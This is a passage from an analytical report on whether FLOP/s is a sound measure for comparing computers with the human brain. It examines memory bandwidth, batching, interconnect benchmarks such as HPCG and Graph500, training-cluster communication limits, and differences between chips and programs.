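The TOP500 project ranks supercomputers by High Performance Linpack (HPL), which solves a large system of linear equations and reuses each number many times. It also publishes results for the High-Performance Conjugate Gradient test (HPCG), which works on sparse matrices and does little arithmetic on each number it fetches from memory. TOP500's *HPCG* (2025) reports the November 2025 results, in which El Capitan reached 1,809 petaFLOP/s on HPL but only 17.41 on HPCG, while Fugaku reached 442 and 16.00. El Capitan was about four times as fast as Fugaku on HPL but only 9% faster on the more memory-heavy HPCG.

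The Chinese machine LineShine took first place on both tests in June 2026, when TOP500's *HPCG* (2026) gave these results:

| Machine | HPL (petaFLOP/s) | HPCG (petaFLOP/s) | HPCG as a share of HPL |
|---|---|---|---|
| LineShine | 2,198 | 22.00 | 1.0% |
| El Capitan | 1,809 | 17.41 | 1.0% |
| Frontier | 1,353 | 14.05 | 1.0% |
| Aurora | 1,012 | 5.61 | 0.6% |
| Fugaku | 442 | 16.00 | 3.6% |

TOP500 (2026) reported no change among the ten leading systems on the November 2026 list, with LineShine still first on HPCG. Aurora runs HPL more than twice as fast as Fugaku but HPCG only about a third as fast, so ranking the two by dense arithmetic puts the slower machine first for work like HPCG. GPUs don't fully explain why HPCG scores are so far below peak speed, because LineShine has no GPUs and its HPCG score is still only 0.8% of its theoretical peak, which IT-Online's *Chinese debutant is world’s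 most powerful supercomputer* (2026) gives as 2,736 petaFLOP/s.

These shares are close to the roofline model's 1% limit for an H100 on sparse matrices. Memory bandwidth is probably not the only cause, because HPCG also requires processors across the machine to exchange results and wait for one another. But the test shows that a machine can leave 99% of its processing power unused on a program that engineers consider realistic. A matrix of a brain's connections would also be sparse.

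### Generating text

Text generation has low arithmetic intensity, meaning it does few operations per byte read from memory. To choose each token, a language model multiplies a column of numbers by its weight matrices, reading each weight once and using it in two operations. A 16-bit weight takes up two bytes, so the model does one operation per byte.

When Llama-3 8B, a model with 8 billion weights, runs on an A100, reading its 16 GB of weights at 2 TB/s takes 8 milliseconds, and the arithmetic takes about 0.05 milliseconds. In Reddi's analytical model, 10% more bandwidth cuts the delay by 8.8%, while 10% more peak FLOP/s has no effect because the formula counts only the longer of the two times. On a real chip, the extra FLOP/s might help, but only slightly, because reading the weights takes about 150 times as long as the arithmetic.

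Measurements show an effect in the same direction. Gholami and his colleagues ran two models of nearly the same size on an Intel processor: GPT-2, which generates text one token at a time, and BERT-Base, which processes all its tokens together. The two did largely the same number of operations, yet GPT-2 took much longer at every text length tested. GPT-2 had to fetch its weights from memory again for each token it generated.

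The same model can be compute-bound while reading a question and memory-bound while writing the answer. It processes all the question's tokens together, so it uses each weight many times per fetch. Reddi calculates that a model with 70 billion weights, on two H100s, would read a 512-token question at about 7,000 tokens per second and write its answer at 48. The FLOP/s rating describes the reading speed fairly well but overstates the writing speed by a factor of more than a hundred.

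### The H20 and the export rules

To restrict chip sales to China, the US government had to choose how to measure chips. From October 2023 the limits depended on processing power and processing power per unit of chip area. NVIDIA designed the H20 to stay below these limits. It does 148 teraFLOP/s at 16 bits, about 15% as many as the H100, but has more memory (96 GB) and more memory bandwidth (4 TB/s) than the H100.

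With a ridge point of 37, the H20 is poorly suited to training and to processing long prompts. But under the roofline model, it is 19% faster than the H100 at generating a single stream of text, because only memory bandwidth limits the speed of that task. A regulator who compared the two chips by FLOP/s would have rated the H20 at a seventh of an H100.

In April 2025 the US government told NVIDIA that it would need a licence to sell China the H20 or any other chip that matched its memory bandwidth, its interconnect bandwidth or a combination of the two. According to NVIDIA's regulatory filing, the official reason was the risk that the chips would end up in a Chinese supercomputer. The filing doesn't mention text generation, though the chip's usefulness for it was widely discussed at the time. The government agreed to license sales again a few months later, so the episode is weaker evidence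 that officials settled on a new measure than that they recognised the gap in their existing one.

### Reading a brain's synapses

For each spike, the reference brain performs ten operations and reads one synapse, stored as one byte, so its arithmetic intensity is 10 operations per byte. At that intensity, memory bandwidth limits the reference chip to 3.35 × 10^13 FLOP/s, about 3% of its peak. Running the brain therefore takes the bandwidth of 30 chips, although the peak FLOP/s of one chip would be enough.

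A program that reads a synapse only when a spike reaches it needs thirty chips. But GPUs are fastest on dense matrices, where they read every entry whether or not it affects the answer. A program that updates the whole brain this way every ten milliseconds reads each synapse 100 times a second. That requires 10^16 bytes per second, the bandwidth of about 3,000 chips. With one-millisecond steps, it would need 30,000. In his exchange with Byrnes, Cannell estimated that bandwidth alone would require a hundred gaming GPUs, which roughly assumes a program that reads synapses only when spikes reach them.

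Even the sparing program has to lay out its memory carefully, because memory chips deliver data in blocks. Ma and Patterson give 32 bytes as the smallest read from HBM. If the program stores each neuron's 1,000 outgoing synapses side by side, one spike triggers one long read and wastes almost nothing. If the synapses are scattered, the machine fetches 32 bytes for every one it uses, and the requirement rises from 30 chips to about 950. Reading each target's address as well, at nearly five bytes apiece, raises the requirement for the side-by-side layout to about 170 chips.

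For one brain, memory capacity is often a tighter limit than bandwidth. Storing the synapses takes 1,250 reference chips, which can read their entire memory in 24 milliseconds, or 42 times a second. Bandwidth becomes the tighter limit only if a program reads everything more often than that. But if engineers shrink the memory requirement, as Byrnes expects, they also reduce the number of chips and therefore the total bandwidth. A compact program that still needed 10^14 bytes per second would need 30 chips, even if it occupied only a few gigabytes.

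### Sharing one fetch among many copies

The main reply to this is *batching*. A company that runs a language model for many customers fetches each weight once and uses it on every customer's next token. The column of numbers becomes a matrix, and the intensity rises from one operation per byte to as many operations per byte as there are customers in the batch. A batch of about 300 customers would bring the reference chip to its ridge point, beyond which arithmetic is the limit and FLOP/s are the right measure again.

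Batching has a price, because each request brings data that the others can't use. A transformer keeps a record of the text so far, the *key–value cache*, and rereads it for every new token. Reddi gives the time for one step as

T = (W + bK)/B,

where W is the size of the weights in bytes, b the number of requests in the batch, K the size of one request's cache and B the bandwidth. Adding requests spreads W over more tokens but makes every step longer.

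Suppose eight reference chips, with 640 GB of memory and 26.8 TB/s between them, run Llama-3 70B. Its weights take 140 GB, and by Patel and Singh's figures each request's cache takes 1.3 GB for a text of about 4,000 tokens and 42.9 GB for one of about 128,000. Ignoring the time that the chips need to exchange results, the model would run at these speeds:

| Length of each text (tokens) | Requests in the batch | Time per step | Tokens per second, each request | Tokens per second, total |
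|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4,000 | 1 | 5.3 ms | 190 | 190 |
| 4,000 | 100 | 10 ms | 99 | 9,900 |
| 4,000 | 380 | 24 ms | 42 | 16,000 |
| 128,000 | 11 | 23 ms | 44 | 480 |
| 500 | 450 | 7.9 ms | 127 | 57,000 |

Serving 100 requests at once instead of one halves the speed of each but multiplies the total by more than 50, which is why nearly every company does it. The memory is full at 380 requests, and even then the chips use only 28% of their processing power, which is enough for about 57,000 tokens per second. They reach that full rate with short texts, which have small caches. With very long texts, only 11 requests fit in memory, and the chips use less than 1% of their processing power.

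Batching therefore works when users share most of what the machine reads, but newer language models make this harder. Models that reason at length produce long texts and large caches. Many models also divide their weights into "experts" and send each token to only a few of them. According to Li and colleagues, DeepSeek-V3 leaves up to 95% of its weights unused for a given token. The operator would need a batch of about 6,000 tokens to have 300 for each expert.

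A model generating a single stream of text can get some of the benefit too. In *speculative decoding*, a small model predicts the next several tokens and the large one checks them all in one pass, using each weight several times per fetch. The large model keeps the predictions up to the first wrong one. The speed-up depends on how often the small model is right, so it is large for predictable text and presumably small for difficult reasoning. Storing weights in fewer bits helps at any batch size because there are fewer bytes to read, and Gholami and his colleagues think most models can run with 4-bit weights and lose little accuracy.

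Batching can make arithmetic the limit if enough copies of the reference brain share one set of synapses. Reading all the synapses 100 times a second takes the bandwidth of 3,000 chips, however many copies there are. Each copy also has its own 400 GB record of neural activity, and reading this 100 times a second takes the bandwidth of another 12 chips. The arithmetic is two operations per synapse per reading, or 2 × 10^16 FLOP/s for each copy, which takes 20 chips. Bandwidth and arithmetic both require 7,500 chips at 375 copies, and arithmetic is the limit only above that number of copies.

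At that scale arithmetic has become the limit, as predicted in the reply, and each copy needs 20 chips instead of 3,000. The original count was one chip, and the remaining factor of 20 comes mostly from a dense program doing arithmetic on synapses that no spike has reached. A program that skips those synapses avoids the waste, but it has trouble sharing memory fetches between copies. With one spike per second and one-millisecond steps, a given neuron fires in only one of every thousand copies at any step, so the copies rarely need the same synapses at the same time.

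A forecaster who uses FLOP/s to estimate how many human-level systems a large data centre could run is assuming that the systems are copies that can share memory fetches, and that each has little private memory. The first such system would have no copies to share fetches with.

### Keeping the weights on the chip

Some designers have tried to remove the bottleneck by storing the whole model in SRAM, the fast memory that sits on the same silicon as the arithmetic units. Groq's chip has only 230 MB of SRAM but reads it at 80 TB/s, 24 times the H100's bandwidth. The chip has a 16-bit peak of 188 teraFLOP/s, which puts its ridge point between 2 and 3 operations per byte, so its arithmetic units stay busy with almost no batching. Cerebras makes a processor from an entire silicon wafer, with 44 GB of SRAM and a bandwidth of 21 petabytes per second.

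Such machines generate tokens quickly for each user. Patel and Singh report about 300 tokens per second per user for a 70-billion-weight Llama model on Groq hardware, roughly ten times what an H100 delivers. OpenAI advertised more than 1,000 tokens per second for GPT-5.3-Codex-Spark, a small coding model that it began serving on Cerebras hardware in February 2026. We can't use these rates to rank the two designs because they come from different models, but both are far above Erdil's 50 tokens per second.

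The Groq result requires about 576 chips in nine racks to hold the model. Each chip can read its entire memory in 3 microseconds, but a token takes over 3 milliseconds, so something other than memory bandwidth must limit the speed, presumably the need to run the layers in sequence and pass results from chip to chip. Customers still pay a great deal for this speed. Patel and Singh cite a December 2025 licensing deal, reportedly worth about $20 billion, that gave NVIDIA access to Groq's technology, and a January 2026 agreement under which OpenAI will buy over $10 billion of computing capacity from Cerebras.

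Ma and Patterson are less impressed, writing that language models soon outgrew the on-chip memory of both companies, which then had to add external memory. Cerebras can store the weights externally and stream them onto the wafer one layer at a time, but the link is much slower than the SRAM. With few requests, the arithmetic units sit idle until the weights arrive, so the operator again has to batch requests to keep them busy.

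The same difficulty would be extreme for the reference brain. Reading 10^14 synapses 100 times a second would take the bandwidth of 3,000 H100s or half a Cerebras wafer, but storing those synapses would take about 2,300 wafers or 435,000 Groq chips.

A proposed memory called high-bandwidth flash makes the opposite trade. It stacks flash chips, the kind used in memory cards, and Ma and Patterson expect each stack to hold 512 GB and read at 1.6 TB/s. The synaptic strengths of the reference brain would fit in 195 stacks. Flash delivers at least 4,096 bytes at a time, about four times what one spike needs, so reading the synapses for every spike would take 250 stacks. These two counts are much closer together than those for the H100 or the SRAM machines. But flash wears out when a program rewrites it too often, so Ma and Patterson recommend it for weights that stay fixed, and a brain that kept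 learning would have to store its changing synapses elsewhere.

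## What does communication between processors cost, in brains and in computers?

Storing the reference brain's synapses takes 1,250 chips, which means many of its spikes would have to travel between chips. The links between chips are much slower than a chip's own memory. An H100 reads its memory at 3,350 GB/s, but it exchanges data with the other chips in its server at 900 GB/s, and with chips elsewhere in a cluster at about 50 GB/s in a typical installation.

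Links are also harder to add than processors. Connecting every pair of chips directly takes 28 links for eight chips and nearly 34 million for 8,192, because the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of chips. Real clusters avoid this by passing messages through switches, but the wiring must still grow faster than the number of processors, P, if any processor may need to reach any other at full speed. If the machine is a cube and messages go to random destinations, about half of them cross a cut through the middle, so the number of wires through the cut must grow in proportion to P. Wires have a minimum thickness, so the area of the cut must also grow in proportion to P. The side of the cube then grows with the square root of P and its volume with P^1.5, so a machine with 100 times as many processors takes up 1,000 times the space.

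Raw processing power is proportional to P, so it leaves out the cost of communication between processors. That cost is much lower if engineers can put the processors that exchange the most data next to each other.

### The Graph500 benchmark

Supercomputer designers have a test for this kind of work, Graph500, which ranks machines by how fast they can follow connections through a very large network. Mathematicians call such a network a graph, its points *vertices* and the connections between them *edges*. The test has five steps:

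1. The program generates a long list of random edges.
2. It builds a graph from the list, arranged however suits the machine. The organisers time this step separately.
3. It picks 64 starting vertices at random.
4. From each of them it runs a *breadth-first search*. The search visits all the neighbours of the starting vertex, then all their unvisited neighbours, and so on, and records the vertex from which it reached each new one. The program then checks that the record is valid.
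5. It divides the number of edges by the time the search took, which gives the score in traversed edges per second, or TEPS.

The Graph500 benchmark involves almost no arithmetic. Computers spend most of their time on it looking up vertices in distant parts of memory or sending messages to the processors that hold them. John Gustafson, who was at Intel when Graph500 was new, said that manufacturers had made 64-bit arithmetic so fast that its speed was "almost completely irrelevant at predicting performance for the full range of applications".

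The rankings partly support him. On Graph500's mid-2025 list, Fugaku scored 2.04 × 10^14 traversed edges per second (TEPS) and Frontier 3.0 × 10^13. Frontier does three times as much dense arithmetic per second as Fugaku but traverses the edges of a graph only a seventh as fast.

### The brain's score

A brain can't run Graph500, but one can count how often signals cross its connections. AI Impacts, a research group that studies AI forecasting, did this in AI Impacts' *Brain performance in TEPS*. It treats neurons as vertices and synapses as edges, and counts an edge as traversed whenever a spike reaches a synapse:

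(1.8 to 3.2) × 10^14 synapses × 0.1 to 2 spikes per second = 0.18 to 6.4 × 10^14 TEPS.

The fastest machine on the test at the time was Sequoia, an IBM supercomputer at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, with 2.3 × 10^13 TEPS. In a post announcing the estimate, *A new approach to predicting brain-computer parity* (2015), Katja Grace of AI Impacts concluded that the brain was between one and thirty times as powerful as the best supercomputer.

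The AI Impacts estimate is less independent of computation-based estimates than AI Impacts suggests. Carlsmith's main method also starts from synapses multiplied by spikes per second, and his range for that quantity, 10^13 to 10^15, is only slightly wider. If neuroscientists have the firing rates wrong, both estimates are wrong by the same factor. TEPS does add a different test for the computer.

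Computers now do much better on that test. NVIDIA reports that 8,192 H100s in a data centre run by the cloud company CoreWeave reached 4.1 × 10^14 TEPS and took first place on the November 2025 list. That is 17 times Sequoia's score and four times what the reference brain needs for its 10^14 synapses to each carry one spike per second. The score exceeds all but roughly the top third of AI Impacts' range.

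Dividing NVIDIA's result by the number of chips gives 5 × 10^10 TEPS per chip. By simple arithmetic, the reference brain would then need 2,000 chips and AI Impacts' range would need 360 to 12,800. Nobody has run a brain on such a machine, and the calculation assumes that the score per chip stays the same in a smaller or larger cluster. Other results with H100s show how unsafe that is:

| Machine | H100s | TEPS | TEPS per chip |
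|---|---|---|---|
| TSUBAME4.0 | 512 | 5.4 × 10^12 | 1.0 × 10^10 |
| NVIDIA Eos | 3,328 | 3.9 × 10^13 | 1.2 × 10^10 |
| CoreWeave, mid-2025 | 4,096 | 1.3 × 10^14 | 3.1 × 10^10 |
| MareNostrum 5 | 4,480 | 1.6 × 10^13 | 0.35 × 10^10 |
| CoreWeave, November 2025 | 8,192 | 4.1 × 10^14 | 5.0 × 10^10 |

(Graph500 lists servers. The chip counts assume eight per server for NVIDIA and CoreWeave and four for the other two machines, which fits the number of cores on the list.)

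In the table, the score per chip doesn't fall as clusters grow, and the largest machine has the best score per chip. In principle, it should fall. If a program spreads a random graph evenly over P chips, only one edge in P has both ends on the same chip. With eight chips in one server, the other edges can use the fast links inside the server. With 1,024 servers, 99.9% of edges lead to another server and have to use the slow network. Most of the differences in score per chip must come from software and networks. CoreWeave's score more than tripled when the number of chips doubled, which the added hardware can't explain, and MareNostrum 5 got an eighth of CoreWeave's mid-2025 score from slightly more chips. At MareNostrum's rate, the reference brain would need 28,000 chips.

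NVIDIA attributes its result to a new way of sending messages. Programs for ordinary processors often move the graph data to the processor that needs it, whereas NVIDIA's program sends a small message to the chip that holds the data, and that chip does the work. The program combines many of these messages before sending them, and the GPUs control the network directly instead of going through the server's main processor. Fugaku's speed also rose 47% without new hardware, from 1.39 × 10^14 TEPS on an earlier Graph500 list to the 2.04 × 10^14 that Fujitsu (2024) reported in November 2024. Both runs used 152,064 of its computers.

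The slowdown from working on a larger graph is easier to see at the other end of the list. A single server at Hunan University, with 64 processor cores, scored 1.8 × 10^12 TEPS, as much as 37 of the chips in NVIDIA's run combined. Its graph had 67 million vertices, compared with 2.2 trillion in NVIDIA's, so it fitted in one machine's memory and no messages had to cross a network.

### Is a spike like an edge?

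The most important assumption AI Impacts lists for its estimate is that following an edge is about as much work for a computer as delivering a spike. A spike might carry more information if its exact timing matters, but not much more, because doubling the number of moments at which a neuron can fire adds only one bit to each signal. One of the researchers expected timing to change the result by less than a factor of two.

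A more serious problem is that Graph500 programs don't follow every edge counted in their scores. Late in a search, when the program has reached most vertices, it can work backwards, checking the neighbours of each unvisited vertex only until it finds one that the search has reached. The edges it skips still count towards its score. Several entries on the list use this method. NVIDIA's figures suggest that its program also avoids a lot of traffic. With a 50 GB/s network link for each chip, the cluster could send about one byte for each edge in its score, but identifying one of 2.2 trillion vertices takes 41 bits, or just over five bytes. A brain simulation can't take this shortcut, because every spike that reaches a neuron changes its voltage, so 2,000 chips may be several times too few.

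The graphs also differ from brains in structure. The largest at the time had about 20 times as many vertices as the brain has neurons, but each vertex had an average of 32 edges, compared with 3,600 to 6,400 for a neuron if one counts both incoming and outgoing synapses. AI Impacts argues that this matters little, because search time depends mainly on the number of edges. It expects search time to grow as the number of edges times its logarithm, because longer lists need longer addresses. The brain has up to nine times as many edges as the benchmark's largest graph had, so by this formula each edge would take only about 7% longer to follow. The random graphs are probably harder to search than a brain in one respect, because their edges can link any two vertices, whereas many of the brain's connections are short.

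TEPS also doesn't measure whether a machine can meet deadlines. NVIDIA's cluster takes about 86 milliseconds to search its whole graph, normally in fewer than ten waves, each with an enormous number of edges to work on. A real-time brain simulation with one-millisecond steps would have to complete a thousand small waves every second, with every chip receiving its spikes before starting the next step. A machine could have a very high TEPS score and still be too slow for this, because high throughput doesn't guarantee low latency.

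The estimate leaves out signals inside neurons. Dendrites carry a good deal of information over short distances, so the brain's total communication must be higher than AI Impacts' figure. But a program would almost certainly keep each neuron on one chip, so signals along its dendrites would use that chip's arithmetic and memory bandwidth without adding traffic between chips. This omission is therefore the least troubling of the four for estimating the interconnect.

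AI Impacts used its figure for the brain in a price forecast that has done badly so far. In 2015 one billion TEPS cost about $0.26 an hour, so matching the brain would have cost $4,700 to $170,000 an hour. Grace assumed that the price would fall tenfold every four years, which Grace called a "fairly wild guess". At that rate, it would reach $100 an hour, the wage of a well-paid person, in seven to fourteen years. If an H100 rents for $2 an hour, a billion TEPS in the CoreWeave cluster costs about four cents. That would be a six- or sevenfold fall in ten years, while Grace's rate implies a fall of about 300-fold. The two prices come from different kinds of machine and may not cover the same costs, but that is unlikely to account for most of a gap this large.

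### From communication back to FLOP/s

Carlsmith considered whether the brain's communication could be used to estimate how much computation it does. If two machines are about equal on one measure, and nothing is known about how they compare on another, the best guess is that they are about equal on that too, because a designer who did well on the first probably did well on the second.

Paul Christiano, an AI researcher who advised Open Philanthropy, made a rough estimate that the brain sends 10^11 bytes per second between nearby neurons and 10^9 bytes per second over long distances, assuming about ten bits per spike. A V100 GPU reads its memory at 10^12 bytes per second and exchanges 3 × 10^11 bytes per second with other chips, which is 10 times the brain's rate over short distances and 300 times its rate over long ones. The V100 performs 10^14 FLOP/s, so by this comparison the brain presumably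 performs no more than that.

The answer changes if the comparison includes memory. Carlsmith estimates that 3,000 to 30,000 V100s would be needed to store as much as the brain's synapses do. By the same reasoning, the brain should be credited with the whole cluster's processing power, or 3 × 10^17 to 3 × 10^18 FLOP/s. The brain also runs on 20 watts, while a single V100 uses 300.

His other version of the method uses TEPS. AI Impacts had compared eight leading supercomputers and found that they all did roughly 500 to 600 FLOP/s for each TEPS. If brains have the same ratio, AI Impacts' TEPS range for the brain converts to 10^16 to 3 × 10^17 FLOP/s.

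That ratio has not stayed constant. Fugaku does about 2,200 FLOP/s per TEPS and Frontier about 46,000. At Frontier's ratio, the brain would do between 8 × 10^17 and 3 × 10^19 FLOP/s, nearly a hundred times as much as Carlsmith reports. The result depends mostly on which computer is used for the comparison, so it is weak evidence about brains.

Carlsmith had already warned that the ratio of communication to computation in computers changes over time, that the best balance varies from task to task, and that evolution worked under different constraints from engineers. He hadn't vetted either estimate and put little weight on them. He was more hopeful about comparing what a designer gains from a little more communication with what they gain from a little more computation. If someone claimed that the brain does 10^20 FLOP/s, one could object that evolution would have done better to spend some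 of that energy and space on more communication. Nobody had worked this out in enough detail to produce a number.

### What the cortex spends on signalling

The brain seems to use a lot of energy on communication. In *Communication consumes 35 times more energy than computation in the human cortex*, William Levy and Victoria Calvert (2021) estimated how much energy the cortex uses for each job. They counted the energy available as ATP, the molecule that powers cells, whereas the usual figure of 20 watts for the brain counts the energy in the glucose it receives. They assigned 0.1 watts to computation and 3.5 watts to long-distance communication, in which they included sending spikes and releasing chemicals at synapses.

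Other audits divide the energy differently. AI Impacts, working from Lennie's figures, says only that communication takes at least 10% of the brain's energy. Carlsmith cites a 2012 audit of the cortex by Howarth and colleagues, in which spikes take 16%, maintaining the resting voltage of cells 15%, synapses 44% and general upkeep 25%. Whether communication dominates in that audit depends on whether the work of synapses counts as communication or computation, since signals both arrive and combine there. Synapses and spikes together take 60% if both count as communication, but if synapses count as computation, they take nearly three times as much as spikes. The ratio of 35 to 1 therefore reflects a choice of definition as well as a measurement, although in every audit, moving signals takes a substantial share of the energy.

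Because communication uses so much energy in the brain, AI Impacts infers that it is a bottleneck there. Otherwise, the brain would have evolved to use that energy for something else. AI Impacts also infers that communication may be a bottleneck for a computer of similar ability. The step from brains to computers is weak, as AI Impacts partly concedes. Communication may use so much energy in the brain just because nerve fibres need a lot of it to send signals. They let ions through a membrane and pump them back, over and over along their length. A computer that sends the same signals through copper or glass has different energy needs and could easily have a different bottleneck.

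### Data movement in training clusters

Today's AI systems run into communication limits mainly during training, when thousands of chips work on one model. Developers divide the work in two main ways. In *data parallelism*, each chip or group of chips has a copy of the model and processes its own share of the examples, then they all average their corrections to the weights. In *tensor parallelism*, several chips each compute part of every layer's result, and they must add the parts together before any can start the next layer.

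In data parallelism, chips can send the corrections for one layer while they calculate those for another, which hides much of the delay. Tensor parallelism doesn't allow this, because the next layer needs the sum. Pati, Aga and colleagues (2023), in *Computation vs. Communication Scaling for Future Transformers on Future Hardware*, showed that the arithmetic per byte sent is then proportional to

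(H + SL)/TP,

where H is the width of a layer, SL the length of the text in tokens and TP the number of chips that share the layer. Wider models do more arithmetic per byte, which helps. But models had grown about 1,000-fold while the memory of a GPU grew fivefold, so developers had to split each layer among more chips, and every doubling of TP halves the ratio.

Pati and colleagues timed parts of a model on existing hardware and extrapolated to larger models and faster future chips. They projected that communication would take up 40 to 75% of training time, with the highest figures if arithmetic kept improving much faster than networks. In the next generation of chips, however, arithmetic and networks improved at nearly the same rate. NVIDIA's B200 has 2.3 times the H100's 16-bit FLOP/s and twice the bandwidth on its links to nearby chips.

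In *Data movement limits to frontier model training* (2024), Erdil and David Schneider-Joseph modelled how large a three-month training run can get before data movement stops it. Under their baseline assumptions, chips start to spend much of their time waiting for data once a run exceeds about 10^28 FLOP, a hundred times the largest run at the time. Above about 10^31 FLOP, a run can't finish in three months even if the developer accepts very low utilisation.

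A rough calculation shows where a limit of that size comes from. Suppose a developer follows the common rule of training on 20 tokens per weight, and training takes six FLOP per weight per token. A run of 10^31 FLOP then trains about 3 × 10^14 weights on 6 × 10^15 tokens. Training adjusts the weights after each batch of examples, and each adjustment has to wait for the one before. Batches of four million tokens require 1.4 billion adjustments, which leaves 5.5 milliseconds for each. If the model has 100 layers and its chips exchange results four times per layer, they have 14 microseconds for each exchange and the arithmetic before it. By Erdil's figures for the A100, even a small matrix multiplication takes 4.5 microseconds. More chips can't shorten this sequence, so depth again limits what extra cores can do.

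The developer can relax the limit by using larger batches or a model with fewer, wider layers. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph say that either change, if it works, could allow much larger training runs. But beyond some batch size, extra examples hardly improve each adjustment to the model.

Clusters have since grown close to the lower of the two thresholds. ITPro's *The AI data center boom is sapping the strength of the Top500* (2026) cites figures from the research group Epoch AI showing that the two largest AI data centres together have the processing power of 2.1 million H100s. If a developer could use both for a single run at 40% of their peak, the run would perform about 7 × 10^27 FLOP in three months. NVIDIA also now sells racks in which 72 GPUs share fast links, up from the usual eight in the H100 generation, so developers can split a layer across more GPUs before they have to use the slower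 network. This should raise the 10^28 FLOP threshold, but it should affect the 10^31 limit less, because that limit depends more on delays than on bandwidth.

These limits apply to each training run separately. A company with two million chips can still train 20 models at once on 100,000 chips each and keep all the chips fairly busy. Its total FLOP/s is therefore a reasonable measure of how much training it can do in a year, but a poor measure of the largest model it can train.

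### Keeping traffic local

The usual reply to worries about communication is that a sensible designer doesn't send messages to random places. Brains don't seem to send them at random either. Christiano roughly estimates that only about 1% of the brain's traffic between neurons travels long distances. AI Impacts points out that a graph with mostly local connections behaves much like a smaller graph.

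The network traffic needed to simulate the reference brain depends heavily on how its neurons are distributed among chips. The brain has 10^11 neurons, each with 1,000 outgoing synapses and firing once a second. When a neuron fires, the machine can send one message to each chip that holds any of its targets, rather than one per synapse, and the receiving chip can look up which synapses to update. If the targets were scattered at random over 1,250 chips, they would be on about 690 of them. At five bytes per message, enough to identify the neuron that fired, each chip would have to send about 275 GB/s, more than five times what a 50 GB/s network link can carry. If the program placed neurons so that each one's targets were on only ten chips, each chip would send 4 GB/s, less than a tenth of the link's capacity.

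Small messages carry a lot of overhead, but the program could group them. In the random case, each chip would send about 44,000 spikes to every other chip each millisecond, and it could group these into a single block of 220 kilobytes. With local placement, each chip would send spikes to fewer chips. For this kind of program, communication looks like a smaller obstacle than storing the synapses, which is the reason it needs 1,250 chips. Experiments with brain simulations are needed to determine how spike traffic behaves on real machines.

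Developers of AI systems use the same principle. They put chips that share a layer in the same server or rack, where links are fast, and use the slower network to average corrections, which can happen while the chips do other calculations. This works because developers know in advance which chips will need to exchange data. It works less well for models that divide their weights into experts, because developers can't predict which experts, and therefore which chips, a token will need.

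## Does the design of the chip and of the program change the amount needed?

Slow memory or slow links can leave a chip's arithmetic units idle, so two chips with the same peak FLOP/s may do very different amounts of work in the same time. One program may also reach the same result as another with far fewer operations. Either difference makes it odd to give the processing power needed to match the brain as a single number, such as 10^15 FLOP/s, without specifying the chip and the program.

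Defenders of the metric can reply that any general-purpose computer can run any program, given enough memory and time. A worse chip or a worse program then just multiplies the processing power needed, and a forecaster who knows by how much can correct for it:

FLOP/s needed = FLOP/s for a reference design × chip factor × program factor

The reply is only useful if somebody can predict the two factors, or if they are small enough to ignore.

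### Chips with nearly equal FLOP/s

Jouppi, Kurian and colleagues (2023), in *TPU v4*, compared Google's AI chip of that name with Graphcore's IPU Bow and NVIDIA's A100 on MLPerf, an industry test that measures how long a system takes to train standard neural networks. The networks were the text model BERT and the image classifier ResNet. Speeds are for systems with about the same number of chips.

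| Rival | TPU v4's peak FLOP/s relative to the rival's | TPU v4's speed on BERT | TPU v4's speed on ResNet | TPU v4's work per peak FLOP/s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IPU Bow | 1.10 | 4.3 times | 4.5 times | about 4 times |
| A100 | 0.88 | 1.15 times | 1.67 times | 1.3 to 1.9 times |

Part of the A100's shortfall comes from how NVIDIA states the peak. NVIDIA calculates it at a clock speed of 1,410 MHz, but when Google's engineers ran BERT on the chip, the clock averaged 1,280 MHz because NVIDIA's software limited the chip's power. At that speed, the A100's peak is about 3% above the TPU's, and the TPU's advantage per FLOP/s on BERT shrinks from a factor of 1.3 to 1.2.

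Google reported these figures for its own chip. MLPerf also lets each company choose the size of its system, and Graphcore entered only two of the five tests, so the fourfold gap may reflect how much effort each company put into its software as well as differences between the chips. On-chip memory would not have predicted the ranking either, since the IPU came last with 900 MB of fast memory on the chip, against 160 MB for the TPU and 40 MB for the A100.

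Changes to a single chip are better evidence. When the engineers switched on a 128 MB block of the TPU's on-chip memory, programs ran 1.18 times as fast with the same peak FLOP/s. Rearranging the links between chips and retuning the model to match increased speed by a further factor of 1.2 to 2.3 in the examples they report. The largest gain came from SparseCores, units that take up 5% of the chip and speed up recommendation models five- to sevenfold. Those models spend much of their time looking up entries in very large tables, which involves hardly any arithmetic.

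A newer case shows how much software can matter. In 2026 SemiAnalysis, a research firm that covers the chip industry, tested several chips on DeepSeek V4 Pro, a language model whose weights are a mix of 4-bit and 8-bit numbers. AMD's MI355X and NVIDIA's B200 have roughly the same theoretical 4-bit peak, about 10 petaFLOP/s. NVIDIA's chips could run the model in its original form on the day of release, but on the MI355X the testers had to use a version with 8-bit weights throughout. That change halves the chip's peak for most of the arithmetic and doubles the bytes it has to fetch for each weight that was originally 4 bits. A software update can close a gap like this, so the result is a poor guide to the AMD chip's eventual speed.

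Which chip performs best also depends on the program. According to *Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis*, Sequoia Capital's summary of a podcast interview, DeepSeek designed its models' experts to suit the H100's generation of chips, and TPUs struggle to run them. Patel argues that designing the model, the low-level code and the chip together can turn a series of twofold gains into a hundredfold one. Seven independent doublings would be enough, but the summary gives no measurements to show that the gains are independent.

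Chip designers have to guess years in advance which programs their chips will run. Recurrent networks, which read text one word at a time, made up 21% of Google's TPU use in April 2019. By October 2022 they accounted for 2% of training on TPU v4, and transformers for 57%. Jouppi and colleagues remark that special circuits for recurrent networks would have been little use by then.

For chips of the same generation running programs that suit them, the chip factor seems to be between one and about four. That is small compared with the ten-thousandfold range in Carlsmith's estimates for the brain, and an engineer can measure it before buying anything. The factor is much larger when the program doesn't suit the chip.

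### An operation is not a fixed unit

Multiplying two n-digit numbers by long multiplication takes n² single-digit products. A 64-bit floating-point number has 53 significant binary digits, the usual 16-bit kind has 11, and the 4-bit kind on the newest chips has two. One multiplication takes 2,809 single-digit products at 64 bits, 121 at 16 bits and four at 4 bits, but the whole multiplication counts as one FLOP in every case. A manufacturer can therefore raise a chip's rated FLOP/s many times over by using shorter numbers.

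Operations on shorter numbers often work just as well for neural networks. In 2023 engineers used 6-bit numbers to train language models with up to 1.5 billion weights, and the models did as well as those trained with 32-bit numbers. Models with 4-bit weights did slightly worse. The early growth in FLOP/s from shorter numbers was therefore real progress for AI, though it didn't help physicists who need 64 bits.

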